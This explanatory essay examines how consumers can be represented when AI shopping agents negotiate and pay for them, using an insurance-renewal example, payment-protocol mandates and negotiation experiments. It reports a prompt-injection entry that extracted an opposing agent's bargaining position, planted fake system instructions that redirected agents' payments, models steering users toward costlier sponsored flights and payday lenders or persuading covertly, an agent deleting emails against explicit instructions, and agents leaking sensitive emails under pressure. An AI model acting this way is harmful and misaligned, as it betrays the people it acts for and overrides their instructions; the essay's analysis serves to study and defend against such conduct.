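# Institutions that represent human interests in transactions between AI agents

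## What changes when software agents deal with each other and no person is watching?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, including purchases and negotiations. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), explains that the user gives an agent a goal and the software picks the actions. Businesses are also using agents to sell, so two agents can now handle a purchase from first enquiry to payment.

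The buyer is therefore not there to look after her own interests, and one proposed remedy is an institution that represents her. The candidates include companies with a legal duty of loyalty to the people who use their agents, data trusts (trustees who manage data for their members), consent managers (registered services through which a person grants or withdraws permission to use her data) and guardian agents (AI agents that supervise other agents). Whether any of them can represent her credibly depends on what powers they have, who pays them and how they have behaved so far. Stock-market trading halts and proxy voting by investment funds are older attempts to solve similar problems, and both have long records.

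Consumer agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that a quarter of them use it daily, that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The number of accounts is a loose measure of use, and internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* a few weeks after the launch showed that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

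OpenAI's rival product, Dots, also arrived in September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened it to those paying $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

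### A home insurance renewal

Suppose a woman's home insurance runs out at the end of the month. Before leaving for work, she tells her agent to renew the policy, keep the cover at least as good as it is now, and spend no more than $1,800.

She is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent or intermediary acts. The company that offers and runs her agent is the provider. An intermediary is any institution or system between her and the other side of the deal. The provider is already one, and a data trust or a guardian agent would be another.

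The agent first signs in to her current insurer's website and copies her details: the rebuilding cost, the deductible, and the claim she made four years ago for a burst pipe. Suppose it then finds twenty sellers. It sends each one her address, the age of her roof, and details of the alarm and the burst pipe, which insurers need to price a policy. Twenty companies now have this information, and at most one will insure her.

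The insurers' agents then send quotes, ask for more details, and offer a lower premium in exchange for a higher deductible or a two-year term. Her agent makes counter-offers. Bargaining experiments have found that an agent's skill at this depends partly on the model behind it. Eventually her agent accepts one insurer's terms and pays.

At that point she probably has a binding contract, although nobody has read it. In the United States the governing rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. In 1999 the typical case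 was a carmaker's computer reordering parts from a supplier's computer, but the rule also covers the insurance renewal. Ordinary law still governs the contract's content, so any consumer protections that apply to insurance apply here too.

The United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, and the European Law Institute issued model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The institute plans to add standard contract terms through a project called *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, which is due to run until March 2027.

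In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else. Software cannot be one, because it can neither owe a duty nor pay damages, but its provider can. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a court might treat a company offering a purchasing agent as the customer's legal agent, depending on the terms the customer accepted and how she set up the software. The company would then be a fiduciary, legally required to put the customer's interests before its own within a given task. Providers may prefer to avoid that duty, and Stern and Greenwood point out that they can try to do so by describing themselves in their terms as independent contractors. Providers may also have a financial incentive to favor the other side. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while keeping the basic service free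 for consumers. Under that model, an insurer would pay the company whose agent is bargaining against it.

### How authority passes down the chain

At every step, the other party has to decide whether to treat the agent's message as coming from the person it represents. Several technical layers with quite different functions affect that decision.

The crudest way for a customer to authorize an agent is to give it her password. The Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for dealings between personal agents and companies, describes the current situation as "all or nothing". A company either shuts agents out altogether or lets them in under the customer's own login, with all of her powers over the account, so an agent sent to read her insurance policy could also cancel it.

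With OAuth, a widely used sign-in standard, she signs in on the insurer's own page, and the insurer issues the agent a token that gives limited access to her account, so the agent never holds the password. Under the Personal Agent Protocol, she chooses whether the agent can view her account, make changes, or both. These categories are broad. Permission to make changes covers correcting a phone number and, unless the insurer sets narrower permissions, lowering the sum insured. The access also lasts until she or the company revokes it, so a permission she grants for one renewal may still apply at the next. Companies can also still let agents sign in with the user's email and password.

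It matters who writes such a standard. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists the developers as Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. They include makers of personal agents, payment and software firms and a large retailer, but no consumer organisation.

Connection protocols form another layer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives models a standard way to reach outside data and tools, such as an insurer's quotation system. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different platforms communicate, so it could carry the negotiation between her agent and an insurer's. Neither protocol determines what she has authorised her agent to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that MCP still treats authorisation as optional, that developers have implemented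 it unevenly, and that attackers can intercept and read agents' messages where it is missing. They add that neither MCP nor A2A limits the commercial use of data gathered during these exchanges or creates a duty of loyalty to the user. An insurer that declined to cover her could therefore keep a record of her burst pipe without breaching either protocol.

Payment needs something stricter. Existing systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, according to the introductory page of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google developed AP2 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would build specifications for purchases by agents on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard contribution that Google describes as a standard for tamper-proof logs.

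A mandate is a recorded, limited and revocable instruction on what an agent may do for its principal. AP2 uses mandates in the form of digitally signed files. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, has two types. The Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and goes to the seller, and the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the firms handling the payment. A closed mandate of either type covers one final purchase at one price, while an open one contains only the limits the eventual purchase must meet.

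If the woman is at her screen, she sees the finished offer and approves it, and her approval produces the closed mandates. If she is at work, the sequence is longer:

1. Before the search, her agent drafts open mandates with her limits in them, and she approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that has to run on ordinary predictable code with no AI model involved. The mandates include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and the specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
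2. The agent settles on a policy. The insurer signs the offer, and the agent signs closed mandates with its own key. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, ties them to that exact offer, so nobody can alter the price afterwards without detection.
3. The insurer's software compares the offer with her purchase limits. The firm that holds her card details compares the payment with her payment limits. A failure at either point stops the deal and sends back an error.
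4. The seller and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

The agent must receive a rejection for one open mandate before it tries another. This rule is meant to stop it from buying two policies on one authorisation. All the checks run in deterministic code because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

Today, sellers, card issuers and networks do not routinely tell each other what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a framework to give them access to this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

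### What a signed mandate proves

Suppose the agent buys a policy for $1,790 that does not cover burst pipes, when another of the twenty insurers would have sold one that does for $1,500. The signatures are still genuine, the price is under $1,800, the offer matches its fingerprint and every check in AP2 succeeds. The mandate proves that she authorised a purchase within certain limits and that this purchase fell inside them, but it is no evidence that the purchase was good for her.

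Her instruction did say that the cover should be at least as good as before. But AP2 can enforce a limit only if someone has defined it as a formal type, with a data format and a procedure for evaluating it. A price cap is easy to define. To define "at least as good", someone would have to reduce an insurance policy to comparable fields and decide how to weigh a lower deductible against a missing risk. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Hadfield and Koh regard this as a general difficulty with what they call proxy consumers. Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency or specify their preferences over every possible choice. Some gap between what she would have picked and what the agent picks will remain even if everyone is honest.

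The agent also drafts the limits that she approves, so a badly drafted mandate can misstate her wishes before any checking begins. AP2 divides duties among five roles (the shopping agent, the holder of the payment credentials, the seller, the seller's payment processor and the trusted surface), but it allows one company to fill several or all of them. A provider could therefore run the agent, own the screen on which she approves its limits and hold her card. That may be convenient, but it removes much of the protection of having separate parties check each other.

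AP2 covers only the last part of the renewal. It has no mandate for sending her claims history to twenty insurers, which happened before there was anything to buy. It also leaves out delegation between agents, as when her agent passes the search to a specialist comparison agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls this layered delegation, in which an agent relies on a model, a data supplier, a wallet operator or another agent, each of which relies on others. Gong's test is whether every economically important step stayed inside the principal's mandate, and a valid payment signature can show that for only one step.

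### Fifty minutes of reading

She could not keep up by watching the agents work. If her agent exchanges ten messages with each of the twenty insurers, she has 200 messages to review. At 15 seconds each, that would take her 50 minutes, while the agents finish in seconds or minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, 15 seconds is enough for only about 60 words, and insurance policies run to thousands. She could make the agents wait for her at each step, but then using an agent would save her little effort over telephoning the insurers herself.

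Reviewing only the final offer is much more realistic, and probably worth doing for a purchase she makes once a year. But the final page shows her only one policy and one price. It leaves out the nineteen insurers that lost and the information her agent gave them.

People may be unable to oversee their agents for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A person may be too slow to follow the exchange, as described above. She may have enough time but be unable to judge the exchange, because she cannot tell whether a clause on "gradual seepage" excludes the kind of leak she once had. Or she may not know that anything is happening. If an insurer asked her agent about past water damage, the agent might find a plumber's invoice in her email and pass it on, and she would learn of this only through her premium, if at all.

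Slower agents would help with the first of these problems, but a woman who cannot interpret the clause needs someone with expertise. If she doesn't know there is a decision to examine, neither more time nor expertise will help much, and the remedy has to start with a duty on somebody else to notice the decision and either tell her or act for her. Disclosure, the usual remedy in consumer law, works poorly for all of these problems. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that it works only for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate what she reads, and an alternative if she dislikes it. They also point out that she may never see the options her agent passed over. Their example is Amazon, which as of August 2026 did not tell users how its shopping agent weighed Amazon's own products against alternatives.

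### Before, during and after the deal

One way a representative can protect an absent person is to set limits before the deal, such as a price cap, a list of acceptable insurers, a rule that claims history goes only to the three cheapest insurers, or an expiry date. Limits take few resources and work at any speed, so they suit a principal whose only difficulty is being slower than the agents. But somebody has to foresee the problem, and few people would think to forbid their agent to read out a plumber's invoice.

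A limit also needs something outside the agent to enforce it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox despite her clear instruction to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. In AP2, the insurer and the payment firm check the price cap in their own code, so if an agent ignored the cap, its payment would be refused.

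During the deal, a representative can check each step and halt the process when something looks wrong. It has to work at the agents' speed, so for most purposes it must be software, or a rule that stops everything until a person arrives. AP2 includes checks at this stage, but the seller and the payment firms carry them out, and they confirm only that the purchase was authorised. None of the protocol's five roles has a duty to ask whether the policy is sensible for this woman. An institution that represented her would have to ask that, and it would need access to the rejected offers to find out.

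After a deal, the remaining protections are records, reversal and compensation. AP2's mandates and receipts give good evidence of what was authorised and bought, but the specification leaves open how long anyone must keep them and how a dispute proceeds. Even if an insurer cancels a woman's policy and refunds the premium, it cannot retroactively cover a pipe that burst in the meantime, and there is no practical way to make nineteen other companies delete her claims history. Someone also has to complain, and she has no reason to if she never learns that a better policy was on offer for $290 less.

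## Do people get worse deals when agents bargain for them?

The woman who overpaid by $290 is invented, and most of the evidence on whether agents make purchases like hers comes from experiments, not from customers of Muse or Dots. Most of the experiments are simulations with invented buyers and no real goods, but in two experiments people received real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' own belongings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) let people choose an e-book to keep. Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested, which matters a lot for some findings and very little for others.

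Her agent could have lost her the $290 in four ways. It could have made a mistake, such as accepting the first quote that met her limits. The insurer's agent could have been the better negotiator. The insurer could have tricked her agent with a false claim or a hidden instruction. Or the company that runs her agent could have steered it towards an insurer that pays the company for customers. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to out-negotiate or trick, but it doesn't protect her from a company that wants the insurer's fee.

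### What an agent can save her

Without an agent, someone whose insurance is about to expire might phone two insurers or just let the old policy renew. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to make it easier to search and check prices, and they note that better-informed buyers can force sellers to compete harder. Agents can also ask questions that a person would not bother to ask. For example, businesses rarely list every configuration of a product online, so a customer has to call to ask about the others.

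*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this argument in a market simulated at Microsoft. Up to 100 customer agents dealt with up to 300 business agents representing Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items plus one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and the customer agents had to ask about prices and features. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus what she paid.

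GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain when the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. They did less well with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, because they could also find out about the seating.

Some bargains would never take place without software. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Walmart has used an automated system since 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. Project Deal is a small consumer example. Its 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no human approving any of them, and 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for such a service. The participants were Anthropic employees whom the company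 had given $100 each to spend, so they were probably easy to please. Still, people can be better off with a deal on slightly poor terms than with no deal.

Theory also gives reasons for caution. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which software with a slightly inaccurate picture of what a person wants searches an unlimited pool of possible matches for her. If enough different qualities matter, she does better by meeting just two candidates herself. The model is about matching people with each other, but it suggests that agents will do better at buying flights, where mainly price and schedule matter, than at buying insurance. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence that sellers' pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high.

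### Mistakes

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Such stories show that agents make costly mistakes, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured AI agents' error rates in a simulation. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of real products, from electronics to houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers tested buyers with five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in about 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6%, and the other models in 0.4% to 5%.

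A price cap that someone else enforces, as in AP2, would stop this error, but it wouldn't make an agent bargain. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with larger budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and the average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the most and least generous budgets. Part of that gap exists because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Some buyers also disclosed their budget when asked, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the listed price. The stronger models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and the two DeepSeek models, did not overpay in this way.

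This result could be a problem for anyone who relies on spending limits. The insurer sees the woman's AP2 limits only after the price is settled, but if it kept the figure, it would know what she had been prepared to pay when it quoted for next year.

Better models seem to avoid the most basic mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts between businesses. The baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the mid-tier models in 0.6% and the flagship models in none. Consumers on free plans may not have access to the flagship models.

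Agents' tendency to accept the first offer may be harder to fix. When three business agents sent proposals to a customer's agent in the Magentic Marketplace, every model chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time, so a better offer that arrived later could not win. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behave like this, an insurer gains more from faster software than from a lower premium. Some stock exchanges already delay orders to reduce the value of speed.

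Longer lists of options also led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they were shown. This weakens the argument that agents get people better deals because they can easily search more options. An agent that can reach twenty insurers may still make a worse choice than one that looks at three.

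Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own market design contributed to the effect, and they used fairly simple agents. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may compare offers properly. A rule requiring the agent to collect every quote before accepting one would be easy to write, but someone has to know it's needed.

### A stronger agent on the other side

Zhu and colleagues used two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with each other as their baseline. When a weaker model replaced one copy, it paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as the buyer or earned 7% to 14% less as the seller. On an $1,800 premium, 2% is $36, which few people would notice or dispute.

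The seller's choice of model mattered much more than the buyer's. When the opponent was always GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's moved it by 2.6. On those figures, the woman would gain little by paying for a better agent to buy her insurance, but more by paying for one to sell her car.

Project Deal found larger effects on buyers. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic then ran four versions of the same market. In two, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running instead on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

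For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each gap was roughly an eighth of the price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Second-hand goods have no fixed retail price, which may be why buyers and sellers stood to gain or lose so much more than in Zhu's simulation.

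The belongings were real, but the price gap comes from trades that nobody carried out, because employees exchanged goods based only on the one market where Opus represented everyone. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if people believe the expensive one is worth having, although Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using other companies' models.

The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Employees rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 was even-handed. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a modest preference for Opus that a sample of 28 is too small to detect, so the study doesn't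 show that people can't notice when they have a weaker agent.

People probably can't tell when an agent has got them a worse deal, because a customer sees the price she paid and has no way of knowing what a better agent would have got. A body that handled thousands of renewals could compare them and detect a 2% difference that no one could see in a single purchase. This is one of the better practical arguments for having a representative.

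Agents that run on the same model can also differ in how well they negotiate. Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 simulated negotiations. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the differences came from the instructions. Agents told to be warm reached agreement more often but took a smaller share when they did. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but the two sides gained less in total. One of the best entries had its agent prepare for each negotiation by working out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities. That agent reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals.

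In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on what it paid or earned, once Anthropic had accounted for higher asking prices. This is probably because its participants gave a few words of guidance in an interview, while MIT's contestants spent days testing long instructions against each other. Few people will do that much testing to renew an insurance policy, but their insurer will because it sells thousands of policies.

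### Sellers who trick the agent

The MIT entry that claimed the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", cheated by using prompt injection, which means slipping a command into a message so that the model reading it obeys. The command made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever that agent then offered less than it had admitted it could, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept such terms, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The other agents rated it in the bottom 4% for how satisfying it was to deal with, which kept it from winning the overall prize. An insurer that deals with a customer once a year might not care about such a rating. The person who wrote the entry worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

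Bansal and colleagues tried a range of tricks on their customer agents. Some restaurants advertised awards they had never won or customers they had never had, and some warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others planted fake system instructions ordering the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and the planted instructions often sent all of their payments to the restaurant that had planted them. The newer generation of models was harder to trick, but Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that always took the first offer in some conditions, so a restaurant that couldn't trick it could still have won by replying quickly.

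Ordinary marketing also works on agents. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts caused large, predictable shifts in agents' choices. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), shopping agents tend to penalize items labeled "Sponsored" and favor those that a platform endorses. This penalty gives sellers a reason to leave the label off.

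In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues surveyed deployed public servers that supply tools to agents through MCP, the connection standard described earlier (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Of the 101,363 servers they could open, only 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. When a query signaled that the user wanted to buy something, the servers returned substantially different ads.

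Many of these ads were links that earn the server's operator a commission, and the product behind such a link may still be a good match. The researchers did not test whether the ads led agents to buy anything. They also could not examine servers that require a login, so advertising may be more common than they found. They did show, however, that even an honest agent with a loyal provider can receive paid results that it cannot recognise.

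### Providers who steer their own agents

Riedl and Desai give an example of steering. A user asks for an item at under $500. Her agent finds it for $450 from one seller and $425 from another, and buys the $450 one because the company that operates the agent has an arrangement with that seller. She stays within her budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The example is hypothetical, but several teams have since tested whether models would behave this way if their operator asked.

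*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions included a fairly gentle request to favor its sponsors. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. According to the marketing firm Goodie, the rate at which models did this ranged from 28% of trials for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

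Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models, ten of them new to it. The customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between two comparable flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. The models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials. The exact rates are uncertain because they depended on which AI model graded the answers. The ten open models averaged 47% with one grader and 71% with another.

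The size of the site's commission hardly affected which flight GPT-3.5 recommended, but the customer's wealth had a large effect. The model recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in about 90% when she had $200,000. Personal agents that can read a user's email can also estimate fairly well what she can afford.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple remedy. When the customer asked for a neutral table of all the flights before a recommendation, the average rate for the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the rate for the two OpenAI models fell to zero. An instruction from the site to act only for the customer was much less effective on GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models, reducing the rate from 45% to 26%.

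This helps people who suspect something, but others have no reason to ask. The table works best when the options differ mainly in price, and comparing insurance policies would take many more columns. The researchers also did not find that models refuse harmful promotions on their own. When a user described money troubles and the operator had told the model to promote payday lenders, the OpenAI models named such lenders in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Both OpenAI models are old, but some of the open models came out in 2026.

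Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a large catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
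| Chatbot, placed first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing the books first had little effect, so the change in people's choices came from the conversation. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes disclosure will solve the problem.

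The experiment is better evidence that the chatbot influenced people than that they lost out. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others. When offered $1 in place of their book, people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. Once they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. With insurance, the sponsored option would probably not be random, because an insurer that pays for customers has to recover the money somewhere.

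A provider could also steer customers through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which the sponsor's product does well. Suppose the woman's agent asks how low a deductible she wants and never asks about burst pipes. She answers truthfully, and the agent recommends the sponsor's policy because it best fits what she said. An inspector who checked only that choice against her stated wishes would find nothing wrong. The study is a synthetic test and makes no claims about actual consumers.

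It is much less clear how often providers do any of this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping tests models directly, with questions researchers wrote, rather than testing the products consumers use. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answer and separate from the text. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant with no stake in any merchant's revenue can reasonably show alternatives, or tell a customer that nothing meets her needs, even if merchants see that as poor salesmanship. Meta, however, plans to earn a fee on each sale through Muse, which would give its agent such a stake.

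## What makes a representative credible, and what corrupts it?

If the insurer pays a commission to the company that runs the woman's agent, she has good reason to distrust that company. But a company that takes no commissions can still represent her badly, for instance because it never sees the cheaper quote. Political theorists have long asked what a representative owes to absent people, and much of their work starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*.

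Pitkin's simplest definition of representing people is making them "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she then distinguished several meanings of the word. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position. Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. Neither sets a standard for how well the representative does the job. A member of parliament can win a fair election, face another in five years and do nothing useful in between. The standard comes from what Pitkin called substantive representation, which means acting for people in a way that serves their interests. An AP2 mandate records authorisation, but not accountability or substantive representation.

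### Delegates and trustees

Theorists have long disagreed about how much a representative should rely on its own judgement. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people it represents, while a trustee does what it judges best for them. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of the trustee view, argued that the member chosen by the voters of Bristol should use his own judgement in Parliament about the good of the whole nation.

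Suppose the only policy that covers burst pipes costs $1,805, five dollars over the woman's limit. A delegate would report that it had found nothing. A trustee would probably try to buy the policy, assuming she would rather spend five more dollars than go without the cover, but AP2 would reject the payment.

Discretion is useful, but it makes disloyalty harder to prove. If a delegate spends $1,850, anyone can compare that figure with the instruction it was given. If a trustee chooses an insurer that pays it a commission, it can say that this insurer settles claims faster, and that may be true.

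Pitkin advised against picking one model. The representative should be free to act on its own understanding of people's interests, but people should keep the power to judge it, and it should give reasons when it goes against their wishes. Giving reasons is harder for software than for a politician. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents lack the insight into their own workings that honest disclosure requires. An agent's explanation of why it chose a policy may therefore be plausible but wrong, so a reviewer would do better to look at the offers it rejected.

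Pitkin never fully explained how to tell what somebody's real interests are. Interests are easier to identify in insurance than in politics, since nearly everyone wants the same cover for less money. But whether a lower premium is worth a higher deductible depends on the buyer's savings and how much they worry.

### Five requirements

Two of the five requirements for a credible representative come from authorisation and accountability. The other three are practical conditions for serving someone's interests when she is absent and the other side acts quickly.

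1. It needs authority to act. It must be able to refuse an offer, stop a payment or withhold information, and the other side must have to respect that. A guardian agent that notices the missing burst-pipe cover but can only send the woman a message will not stop a purchase that takes four seconds.
2. It needs enough information, including the losing offers, what her agent told each insurer and the burst pipe in her past. A representative that sees only the winning policy cannot know that another insurer would have charged $290 less.
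3. It needs enough speed to act before the harm becomes permanent. An expert who reads the policy three days later is far too late to stop twenty insurers from learning her claims history.
4. It needs independence from the other side. If the winning insurer pays it, a representative may find the cheaper policy in time, have the power to buy it, and still choose the dearer one.
5. It needs to be accountable to her. She must be able to find out what it did, replace it and get compensation. Otherwise an honest but careless representative can buy the wrong policy every year, and she will go on using it.

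These requirements can conflict. A representative that holds all of the woman's records can judge a policy better, but it also has more to leak. An agent can also lose its independence without anyone paying it. Cheong and colleagues describe tests, published in 2026, in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In another test, an agent recognised that it ought to consult its owner about a stranger's request but complied anyway.

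### When disloyalty pays

Assume that the provider of her agent can earn an extra amount b by steering her to a worse policy. There is a chance p that someone discovers it. The provider then pays a penalty F and loses future business worth V. Its expected loss is p(F + V), so if it cares only about money, it stays loyal as long as

b < p(F + V)

If b is $20 and p is 1%, F + V must exceed $2,000 for this one transaction. If p is 0.1%, the sum must exceed $20,000, which is about eleven years of her premiums. Because p multiplies both F and V, neither a huge fine nor a valuable customer makes any difference if nobody checks.

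The logic resembles an argument by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler that better-paid agents will be less corrupt, provided somebody supervises them (cited in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Future business works like a high wage because it gives the provider more to lose. A customer who pays $20 a month and would have stayed for three more years brings in $720 in revenue and less in profit. Even at a 1% chance of detection, the penalty would have to add at least $1,280.

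Actual penalties are often much smaller multiples of the harm. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2020), the broker Robinhood hid its largest source of revenue, which was payments from the trading firms to which it sent its customers' orders. The customers got worse prices as a result and lost $34.1 million in total, even after subtracting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. If it had gained as much as its customers lost, and had expected to lose no business, that penalty would have deterred it only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 52%.

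Agents could easily make detection rarer. Twenty dollars is about 1% of the woman's premium, too little for her to notice, and each customer receives a different quote, so comparing quotes with neighbours would reveal little. But a provider with ten million users who each made one such purchase a year would collect $200 million. It could also steer only the customers least likely to check.

But agents could also make detection much easier. A human broker's phone calls leave few traces, while software can keep every quote, question and answer. An inspector with those records could notice that one insurer wins more often than its prices justify. If inspectors checked a random fifth of all deals and recognised every breach, F + V would need to exceed only $100. But the provider usually holds the records and may decide what goes into them. The records would also contain a great deal of private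 information, which somebody could steal.

The condition treats each breach separately, but a provider would more likely write one steering rule and apply it to all its customers. Discovery would then expose every breach at once. This strengthens deterrence only if the penalty grows with the number of customers affected, so a flat fine would not have that effect.

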